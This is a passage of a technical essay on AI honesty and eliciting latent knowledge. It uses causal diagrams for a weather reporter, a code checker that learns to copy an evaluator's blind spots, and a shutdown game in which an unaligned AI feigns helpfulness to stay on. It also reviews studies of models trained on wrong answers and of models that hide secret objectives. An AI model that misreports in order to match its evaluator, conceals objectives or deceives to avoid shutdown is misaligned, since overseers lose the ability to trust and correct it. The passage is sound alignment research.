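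The result also holds only for "almost all" diagrams. If we drew the probabilities and rewards at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. In one exception that Richens and Everitt describe, a variable changes how widely another quantity varies but not its average. The variable never affects the expected reward, so the agent's choices cannot reveal it.

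Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two possible decisions and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when they set that limit at 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the method found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. But these environments are tiny, and the method starts with a list of the variables and the exact reward function, which an observer of a real system may not have.

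*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the proof for imperfect agents relies on three unstated assumptions: that the agents choose without randomising, that their regret is small after each observation and not just on average, and that they switch between answers in an orderly way. These gaps do no harm in the wind example, which has only two answers and no measurements. A reporter with regret of up to 0.05 might randomise or switch back and forth between answers, but only while q is between 0.679 and 0.75, so the observer's estimate stays within the same limits. Closing the gaps in general also matters for honesty, because Friedl and colleagues build on this proof.

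#### Changes that nobody announces

Richens and Everitt's agent knows which intervention has taken place. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents have to notice such changes with their own senses. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting without being told is harder, so an agent that can do it could also adapt when told, by ignoring the announcement. Their theorem therefore applies to such an agent as well.

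That reply is correct, but the harder task can rule out low regret. Suppose the gauge has a 1% chance of having jammed, nobody tells the reporter, and the weather on each day is independent. After five "no wind" readings in a row, the probability of a jam is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.81

If the reporter sees only the gauge, its best guess is "no wind" for the first four days and "wind" on the fifth, when the probability of wind reaches 0.81 × 0.7, or about 0.56. Until then, it does worse than a reporter who knew about the jam from the start. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) generalises this reasoning to planning, with an agent that tracks the probabilities of both the state of the world and the change that has occurred.

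#### Extensions

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop the condition that the decision must not affect the environment. They show how to recover causal knowledge from optimal policies when it does, including when there are several agents or a series of decisions. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that changes the traffic around it.

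Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use goals instead of interventions. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer offers it a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues, which indicates which it is more likely to achieve. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, the observer can estimate P with an error of at most

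√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Even an optimal agent reveals nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals. The weather reporter also gives one answer at a time, but its choices are informative because they cover many interventions.

An agent that sees its whole environment has no latent variables to answer questions about, so this result does not directly help with eliciting latent knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

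### From low regret to true answers

Friedl and colleagues combine guessability with Richens and Everitt's result for imperfect agents. Let δ be a limit on the agent's regret under every intervention considered. The argument has four steps:

1. Each probability in the agent's subjective model differs from the corresponding one in the objective model by at most a constant times δ.
2. The probability of a complete course of events is a product of these probabilities, so its error is also at most proportional to δ. The same is true of P^A(Y = y and O = o) and P^A(O = o), which are sums of such products.
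3. Dividing the first of these by the second gives P^A(Y = y | O = o), the agent's belief after observing o. For small δ, it differs from the objective probability by at most Kδ, where K is another constant.
4. If Y is guessable, the objective probability of its true value is 1, so the agent gives that value a probability of at least 1 − Kδ. Once Kδ is below one half, the true value has more than half of the probability and must be the agent's best guess.

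Below that level of regret, an honest policy always gives the true answer, so the honest policies about Y are exactly the truthful ones. The agent only has to find the truth more probable than the alternatives, not be certain of it.

The constant K depends on the diagram, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a threshold exists without calculating one. We can do so for the wind. Suppose the gauge is working perfectly, but each of the reporter's probabilities may be wrong by as much as ε. The worst case is a reading of "no wind" when the reporter thinks that the wind blows with probability 0.7 + ε and that the gauge is wrong with probability ε. Its probability for still air is then

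(0.3 − ε)(1 − ε) / [(0.3 − ε)(1 − ε) + (0.7 + ε)ε]

| Largest error in each belief (ε) | Probability the reporter gives to still air | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | "no wind" (true) |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | "no wind" (true) |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | "no wind" (true) |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | "wind" (false) |

The honest answer is always true if ε is below 0.15. For example, if the error in each belief can be up to three times the regret, the regret must stay below 0.05 to guarantee this.

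In this example, the limit on ε is half the probability of the rarer kind of weather. If the air were still on only 1% of days, ε would have to be below 0.005 and regret below about 0.0017. Rare events, such as a theft from the diamond vault, therefore require the most capable agents, and these events are often the ones people most want to ask about.

### Broken sensors and irrelevant variables

The theorem compares policies in an environment where the variable is guessable, and the wind is no longer guessable once the gauge jams. After the jam, the reporter's honest policy is wrong on 20% of days. Some interventions are harmless. If somebody wires the gauge backwards and the reporter knows it, the reporter can say the opposite of the reading and always be right. But a truthful agent needs a truthful policy under every intervention, including those that cut off all its sensors. Without sensors,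 a reporter can always be right about the wind only if the wind never changes.

A theorem about "almost all" diagrams could be true even if it failed for every diagram with a guessable latent variable. A latent variable is guessable only if some of the probabilities in the diagram, such as the probability that the gauge misreads the wind, are exactly 0 or 1, and a diagram drawn at random has zero probability of being like that. The theorem holds for the wind gauge, because an observer can work out the gauge's accuracy from the reporter's choices, just as with the frequency of wind. But a general proof would need a separate argument for diagrams with probabilities of 0 or 1.

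As stated, the theorem also covers too many variables. Friedl and colleagues apply Richens and Everitt's result to every chance variable in the diagram, but the method behind it recovers only those that influence the reward, directly or through something the agent observes. Sunshine qualifies if it affects the measurements, even if the reporter isn't rewarded for answers about it.

Whether people on the beach have their umbrellas up affects neither the measurements nor the reward. If people put up their umbrellas exactly when it rains, and the reporter has a perfect rain gauge, this variable is guessable. But a reporter with no regret might still believe that people put umbrellas up only in dry weather, and then its honest answers about umbrellas would always be false. To rule this out, the theorem needs to require that the variable influence the reward.

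#### Is the reconstructed model what the agent believes?

*An Illustrated Summary* argues that the method shows only that an agent behaves as if it had the model an observer reconstructs, although the argument so far has treated that model as the agent's own. It compares the result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about choices between gambles. If somebody's choices are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work out a utility function that fits them, whether or not the person calculates with one. The reconstructed model also depends on the observer's choice of variables. Describing an agent's views on health in terms of blood pressure and sodium intake would produce a different model from describing the same views in terms of diet and life expectancy.

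Richens and Everitt claim only that the policies are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

A reporter could be just an enormous list, with an answer for every combination of measurements and interventions. If the answers are good enough, an observer can reconstruct an accurate model of the weather from the list. Some philosophers define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour, and on that view the list may well have beliefs about the wind. Others hold that a belief is an internal representation, in which case low regret alone does not show that the list has beliefs. The coincidence theorem holds on the first view. On the second, an agent's internal beliefs might differ from the ones its behaviour implies,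 so its honest answers could be false even if its regret is low.

### Paying for true answers

Developers who can check the facts can pay for true answers, and Friedl and colleagues show that this rewards honesty even if the variable is not guessable. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, an agent that has observed o expects the answer d to earn

1 × P^A(Y = d | O = o) + 0 × P^A(Y ≠ d | O = o) = P^A(Y = d | O = o)

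The agent's expected score is highest when d is its best guess. On a rainy day with a jammed gauge, the reporter gives wind a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, so it expects about 0.90 points for saying "wind" and 0.10 for saying "no wind". Saying "wind" is therefore its best answer, though it will sometimes lose the point.

Every correct answer must receive the same reward. If the reporter got ten points for correctly reporting wind and one for correctly reporting still air, it would maximize its expected score by reporting wind whenever it assigned wind a probability above 1/11.

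Proper scoring rules elicit more information because the forecaster reports a probability. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the forecaster by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who is 90% sure of wind and says so expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected penalty to 0.10, and claiming to be 70% sure would raise it to 0.13.

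#### Why the most probable value can be hard to elicit

Heinrich's 2014 proof about the most probable value, or mode, concerns continuous quantities, so it does not apply to the discrete variables in the formal definitions of Friedl and colleagues. The one-point reward fails for a continuous quantity because each exact value has probability zero, so every answer earns nothing on average. Accepting near misses does not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to wind speeds within 0.05 metres per second of 5, and spreads the other 0.9 evenly between 10 and 20. The mode is around 5, where the probability density is highest. But if any answer within 1 metre per second of the truth earns a point, the forecaster expects 0.1 points for saying 5 and 0.18 for saying 15. A stricter tolerance would fix this case but would fail if the peak were narrower and less probable.

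Rounding makes a continuous quantity discrete. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. If the reporter must answer in whole degrees and has no other information, its best guess is 10, which earns more than any other answer even though it is right only about 8% of the time. Changing the size of the units can change which range of values is most probable.

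Friedl and colleagues also compare these schemes to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, so the auctioneer learns their true valuations. But the auctioneer learns them only by selling the object to the winner. Likewise, the weather reporter's one-point reward works only while a second station checks each answer, so it does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

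## The code checker: why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

The weather reporter was scored using a second station that was never wrong. Developers usually have to rely on people or programs that make mistakes for feedback. In an example by Friedl and colleagues, developers train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. The engineer cannot spot subtle faults, which are the ones the developers most need the agent to report.

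To see what the agent learns, we add the evaluator to the diagram as a variable of its own.

| Variable | Kind | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | chance | nothing |
| Code | chance | correctness |
| Verdict | chance | code, and also correctness if the evaluator can observe it |
| Question | chance | nothing |
| Answer | decision | code, question |
| Reward | utility | verdict, answer |

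An arrow runs from correctness to code because a programmer's mistake leaves traces in the text. The verdict is the answer the evaluator thinks is right. The agent earns one point if its answer matches the verdict and zero otherwise. No arrow runs from correctness to the reward, so whether the code works can affect the agent's score only through the verdict.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator gives its honest best guess about whether the code is correct. If it can observe correctness, its verdict is always true; otherwise, it has to judge from the code alone.

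### The evaluation simulator

An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct. The idea comes from the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues. In their diamond vault example, the reporter is the part of the system that answers questions, and training might produce either of two kinds of reporter. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. If a thief tampers with the camera in a way nobody could notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

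The more general name allows for evaluators that are not people, such as a set of automatic tests or another AI system. In the code example, the simulator labels code "faulty" if it has a fault that the engineer would catch, and "correct" otherwise.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Christiano and colleagues noted that if the human labeller ever makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because only the simulator copies the mistake. Friedl and colleagues turn this remark into a theorem. Writing E for the verdict and Y for correctness, they say that the evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for something the agent may observe in training,

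the most probable value of E given o ≠ the most probable value of Y given o

where o is the observation and both probabilities come from the objective model.

Suppose the agent reads a program in which two processes write to the same record without taking turns. In this invented example, 80% of such programs are faulty, but the fault appears only under heavy load. The evaluator runs each program just a few times, so it misses 90% of the faulty ones. It never rejects a program that works.

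| The program is | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| faulty | "correct" | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| faulty | "faulty" | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| correct | "correct" | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

The agent expects 0.92 points for saying "correct" and 0.08 for saying "faulty", although "faulty" is true four times out of five. The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof has five steps:

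1. The agent earns a point exactly when its answer matches the verdict. After observing o, it therefore expects an answer d to earn P*(E = d | O = o).
2. A robustly capable agent has an optimal policy, so it gives the most probable verdict. Here, that is "correct".
3. Because the mistakes are learnable, there is an observation for which the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Here, the most probable truth is "faulty".
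4. The agent is capable enough to have an accurate model, so its own best guess is also "faulty".
5. Its answer is not its best guess, so its policy is dishonest.

Mistakes that follow no pattern do less harm. If the evaluator could detect every fault but wrote down the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, the agent would expect 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 points for saying "faulty", so honesty would still score higher. But an evaluator less careless than the one in the table can still make dishonesty score higher. When 80% of the programs are faulty, this happens if the evaluator misses more than 37.5% of the faults. If the agent thinks a program has a 55% chance of being faulty, an evaluator who misses just one fault in ten makes "correct" the higher-scoring answer.

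#### Repairing the fourth step

Friedl and colleagues justify the fourth step with the theorem that a capable agent's best guesses are true. That theorem applies only to guessable variables, and correctness isn't guessable here, because one program in five works.

If the agent is exactly optimal, we can use Richens and Everitt's method directly. It recovers such an agent's model without error and does not assume guessability. If we treat the recovered model as the agent's beliefs, the agent assigns a probability of exactly 0.8 to a fault, so its best guess is "faulty".

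A slightly imperfect agent does not need guessability either, because its best guess stays the same as long as its probability differs from the correct 0.8 by less than 0.3. However, an imperfect agent can be honest about rare cases and still count as capable on the training data. If programs of this kind make up 1% of that data, honest answers about them lower the average score by 0.01 × (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.0084 points, which is acceptable for an agent whose regret may be as high as 0.01.

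The theorem's formal statement also assumes too little capability. It requires the agent to be optimal only on a training distribution, but Richens and Everitt's result requires optimal policies under a wide range of interventions. An agent that has merely learned to say "correct" about this kind of program might believe anything about it, including that it works.

An evaluation simulator can be robustly capable and still honest if the verdict does not depend on the truth. Suppose the evaluator passes any code that is neatly laid out, and neatness has nothing to do with faults. The agent can then be wrong about faults without losing points, just as the weather reporter can be wrong about umbrellas. It might believe that 90% of the neat programs work when 80% of them are faulty. It says "correct" every time and earns full marks, and it is honest because that answer is its best guess. To exclude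 this agent, the theorem has to require that correctness influence the verdict.

#### What happens when the labels are wrong

Language models trained on wrong answers show the split between answer and belief that the theorem describes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3.6-27B for wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and then had it make them more and more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and trained a copy of the model on each. On new questions, the trained models gave answers about as wrong as the ones they had learned from. But on multiple-choice questions, they still assigned the highest probability to the true answer.

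The second measure, a probe, gave a less clear result. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, in this case truth, from a model's internal activity. The more wrong the training answers were, the worse the probe distinguished answers of that kind from true ones. If the two measures disagree, it is hard to say what the model's best guess is. Training against belief also affected answers to unrelated questions. When the training questions were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest.

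A model can also resolve the conflict by changing its belief. For 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and another by describing a world in which that outcome had happened. According to the probe, most models trained on the second set came to believe the falsehood. For 11 of the 12 events, models trained on the second set were less misaligned than those trained on the first. Evans and colleagues saw this danger in enforcing honesty alone. In the theorem, robust capability rules it out because a false belief would eventually lower the agent's score under some intervention, but ordinary training tries only a few interventions.

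### When the evaluator is right throughout training

Developers could respond by training only on code that the evaluator can judge correctly. The second theorem shows why this does not guarantee honesty. Suppose half of the programs used in training work and half have obvious faults. After training, the agent also encounters programs with faults that only an expert system would notice, and we assume the agent can recognise these faults.

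| Program | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | "correct" | "correct" | yes |
| obvious fault | "faulty" | "faulty" | yes |
| hidden fault | "faulty" | "correct" | no |

Both agents get every training item right, so feedback on those items cannot distinguish them. If 30% of the programs they check after training have hidden faults, the honest agent is right every time and the simulator is right 70% of the time. An engineer who kept grading would instead mark the simulator right every time and the honest agent right 70% of the time.

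#### Goal misgeneralisation

The proof starts with a more general result about goals. Friedl and colleagues say there is goal-environment ambiguity when two utility functions have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. In the example, "match the truth" and "match the verdict" are two such goals. The second diverges substantially from the first if, in some new circumstances, every optimal policy for the second performs very badly on the first.

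An agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent is capable in training but skilfully pursues a different goal in new circumstances. The simulator needs skill because it has to analyse the code and predict what the engineer will miss, whereas a code checker that cannot follow a new programming language is merely incapable.

By the lemma, goal misgeneralisation is possible whenever a training strategy may produce any robustly capable agent and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal under every intervention.

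1. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent's policies in training are also optimal for the intended goal.
2. It is therefore robustly capable in training, so the strategy may produce it.
3. Because the goals diverge, there are new circumstances in which it does very badly by the intended standard. The agent's goal has misgeneralised.

#### From the lemma to the theorem

The second theorem applies the lemma to honesty. The intended goal is to give the most probable truth, and the other goal is to match the verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the most probable verdict is always the most probable truth, so the environment is ambiguous between the goals. Wherever the evaluator makes mistakes outside training, the two goals require different answers. By the lemma, a strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator instead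 of an honest agent.

The proof treats any such mistake as a substantial divergence, but a mistake on one program in a million would barely change the average score. We can close this gap by intervening so that every program has the hidden fault. The honest agent then scores 1 and the simulator scores 0.

### How much the premise of indifference assumes

A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The argument assumes that the strategy may produce any robustly capable agent, so showing that the simulator is robustly capable in training is enough to show that the strategy may produce the simulator.

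The theorem also concludes only that a training strategy *may* produce a simulator. It doesn't give a probability, so it applies equally to a strategy that always produces one and to a strategy that almost never does. The simulator is not the only alternative to honesty. If ten kinds of program never appear in training, and the agent can call each kind "correct" or "faulty", then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agents agree on all the training items, and only one of them is right about all ten kinds.

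An indifferent strategy could not guarantee good performance on any kind of new case. Trained networks often perform well on them, so real training must favour some agents over others, and the outcome depends on which ones it favours. The simulator is a more serious rival than most of the other 1,022 because a single rule generates all its answers. Christiano and colleagues observe that simulating a human is in a sense the correct way to reproduce human labels.

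In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more than the theorem proves. They write that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A counterexample is a learning algorithm that starts with an honest network and changes it only when it gives a wrong answer. This algorithm uses only behaviour, and if the training feedback is always correct and the network makes no mistakes in training, it returns the same honest network every time. The claim holds only with the premise of indifference. Developers can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by using information other than behaviour or by finding a learning process that favours honest agents.

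### Feedback based on a model's internals

If developers could read the agent's best guess directly, they could reward it for stating that guess, and so train it on programs that no engineer can judge. When a program had a hidden fault, the simulator would lose the point because its answer would differ from its best guess. Friedl and colleagues mention this kind of feedback only as future work.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses a weaker kind of information. Two worlds can have identical camera footage even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator answers every question the same way in both worlds because it relies on the footage, while the direct translator's answers differ. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.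 This would count against a pure simulator, but a reporter could also vary its answers in a way unrelated to the diamond.

Reading beliefs from a network raises the same problem of generalisation as asking questions. Researchers usually train a probe on statements whose truth they know, and it may learn something that matches truth only on those statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds well. A developer who had tested only statements without "not" would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

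### Learning biases that favour honest answers

The other escape relies on how networks learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that networks trained in the usual way fit simple functions before complicated ones. If a model already has a concept of correct code, the rule "say whether the code is correct" may be simpler than one that also represents the engineer's blind spots. Training would then tend to find the honest agent first. But some errors are simple to copy, such as when an evaluator tends to approve whatever the user says, so that "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward.

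The best-known evidence for a helpful bias comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, rather than simply imitating its teacher's mistakes.

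One proposed explanation is that training stops before the student has learned all of the teacher's errors. Such a student scores lower on the teacher's labels than it could, so it isn't robustly capable in the first theorem's sense, and the theorem does not imply that it is dishonest. It might lose its advantage with more training. Other explanations rely on the student's greater capacity or on constraints that keep it from fitting the labels too closely.

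*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to remove wrong labels before the student trains on them. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which labels are right, and the student learns only from the labels it predicts are right. In tests on world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes exceeded training on the true labels. A perfect filter would replace the first theorem's setting with the second's, in which every training label is right but the hardest cases may be missing.

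#### Telling the model about its evaluator

Harris and colleagues leave the errors in but describe the evaluator in the prompt. In the diagram, they add a variable for the evaluator's quality and an information link from it to the answer. After training, they tell the model its evaluator is strict. Even an evaluation simulator should then give true answers, because a strict evaluator would reject anything else.

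The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-digit addition and a user's answer, which the model had to label correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while approving one earned s points, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, s was between 0.5 and 1.5, but the test prompt described an evaluator with s = 0.

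| Training | Wrong sums approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| descriptions in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions combines very different results. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it did not. The test was also milder than it looks, because whenever s was below 1 in training, the model already earned more by rejecting wrong sums. If all values of s were equally likely, a model without descriptions would have earned an average of 1 point for either approving or rejecting a wrong sum. That would explain why it approved about as many wrong sums as before training (47.4%).

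### From easy questions to hard ones

The second theorem does not settle what models do when they learn from easy questions with correct labels and then face hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe for the true answer closed 89% of the performance gap between prompts with and without "Bob", and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe.

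Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran a test similar to the code checker. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. At least in the larger model, some of what the probe learned from comparing numbers carried over to a very different task.

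In another of their tests, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

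These results are also evidence against training without an evaluator. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. Models trained on these labels did as well as or better than models trained with human supervision. But the opinions of a person or a political party can also be consistent and predictable. Canavan and colleagues included several methods that use no labels in their tests, and no method they tried was reliable on all their challenges. But most of the methods were probes, and the tests did not include fine-tuning, so they do not show how a model trained on easy questions would itself answer hard ones.

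#### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave language models a prompt in which every example fit two goals, "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". Each example was an obviously true or false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with its correct label. The models then had to judge 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and 277 claims based on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

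Wen and colleagues repeated the test on versions of the OLMo3 models saved at different points in their initial training. The models switched back and forth between the two rules, so their performance did not improve steadily. A related test used sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout. A developer who tested one version on hard questions could not assume that the next would follow the same rule.

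The differences persisted after further training. Wen and colleagues took one version that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same training in mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the version that had done well scored 36.3% and the other scored 29.8%. Developers may be able to influence which rule a model learns. In a small experiment with the number-pattern test, the choice of training text determined whether the model followed the pattern or the arithmetic. Larger models also followed the intended rule more often than smaller ones.

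#### Admitting mistakes, then admitting secrets

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether honesty about easy questions extends to things the questioner cannot see. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked, and in the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks, some with a secret objective. In one, it was told to book travel for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions exposed with the share of admissions that were genuine, and has a maximum of 1. The trained model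 averaged 0.98 across four tasks, while the original model never admitted anything and scored 0. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

This is better evidence of honest generalisation than a correct answer to a hard factual question, because an agent that repeated what an outside observer would conclude from an apparently normal conversation would have denied having a secret. But the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. A code checker has to report a conclusion it has worked out itself. The training also carried over less well to questions about harm. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

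## The shutdown game: truthfulness judged by what the listener does

To test whether a code checker or a language model is honest, we need to know what it believes. An earlier criterion, from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), uses the listener's behaviour instead. They wanted a definition of deception that mentions no beliefs, because people disagree about whether AI systems have any. Under their criterion, a speaker truthfully signals a variable if the listener acts as it would after observing the variable itself.

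### Diagrams with several agents

A listener who makes decisions is an agent too, so the diagram needs a decision and a reward for each party. Koller and Milch introduced graphs of this kind, called multi-agent influence diagrams, in 2003. Each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent, and each agent has its own policy. Together, the policies determine the probability of every outcome.

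Ward and colleagues' main example is the shutdown game, which they adapted from a signalling game by Cho and Kreps. In it, a human can shut down an AI that may or may not share the human's preferences.

| Variable | Kind | Arrows into it from | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's type | chance | nothing | aligned (1) or unaligned (−1), each with probability 0.5 |
| AI's action | AI's decision | type | help humans (1) or not (−1) |
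| Human's decision | human's decision | action | leave the AI on (1) or shut it down (−1) |
| AI's reward | AI's utility | type, action, human's decision | type × action + 10 × human's decision |
| Human's reward | human's utility | type, human's decision | type × human's decision |

An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both value staying on ten times as much. The human gets a utility of 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 otherwise. Only the AI observes its type, so the human has to judge the type by whether the AI helps.

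The weather reporter's best policy depended only on the environment, but in a game an agent's best policy also depends on what the other agents do. A best response is a policy that earns an agent at least as much on average as any other, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

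### The AI that always helps

Suppose the human shuts down any AI that does not help. An unaligned AI then earns −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing, so it helps. An aligned AI helps anyway, so the AI's best response is to help whatever its type. The table compares this with a policy of helping only if aligned, which reveals the AI's type.

| AI's policy | Type | What happens | AI earns | Human earns |
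|---|---|---|---|---|
| always help | aligned | helps, stays on | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| always help | unaligned | helps, stays on | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |
| reveal its type | aligned | helps, stays on | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| reveal its type | unaligned | refuses, human shuts it down | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |

If the AI always helps, its average utility is 10 and the human's is 0. If it reveals whether it is aligned, both average 1. Revealing this is not part of any equilibrium, because the human would respond by shutting down AIs that refuse to help, and an unaligned AI would then do better by helping.

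If the AI always helps, the human's policy is a best response only because of a tie. Helping no longer indicates the AI's type, so leaving the AI on and shutting it down both earn the human 0 on average. If 60% of AIs were aligned, there would be no tie, because leaving on an AI that helps would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

If only 40% were aligned, the human would want to shut down an AI that always helped. In one equilibrium, all of the aligned AIs and two thirds of the unaligned ones help. A helpful AI is then equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and the human leaves it on one time in ten. An unaligned AI earns −1 + 10 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −9 by helping and also −9 by refusing, so it has no reason to change its policy.

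### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

Ward and colleagues define three incentives, each for a particular equilibrium. S is the speaker, T is the listener and Y is a variable.

1. S has an incentive to influence T's decision if S has some policy that is not a best response and that would change the decision, whichever best response T then made to it.
2. S has an incentive to signal Y if it has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none at any equilibrium of a second model in which T observes Y.
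3. S has an incentive to deceive T about Y if it has an incentive to signal Y, and T's decision differs from the one T would make under every best response in the second model, with the other agents' policies unchanged.

In the shutdown game, revealing its type is not a best response for the AI, because its average payoff would be 1 instead of 10. The human would then also decide differently, shutting down half of the AIs instead of none. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the decision.

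To check the incentive to signal, we add an information link from the AI's type to the human's decision. The human now leaves aligned AIs on and shuts unaligned ones down. Since the AI can no longer influence the decision, it has an incentive to signal its type. It also has an incentive to deceive, because the human leaves every AI on without the link but shuts half of them down with it.

Ward and colleagues intend "incentive to signal" to include an incentive *not* to pass on information, so an AI whose behaviour carries no information can still have one. The definition implies that nobody can have an incentive to deceive an agent about a variable the agent already observes. In that case the second model is the same as the first, and a speaker cannot both have and lack an incentive to influence the same decision.

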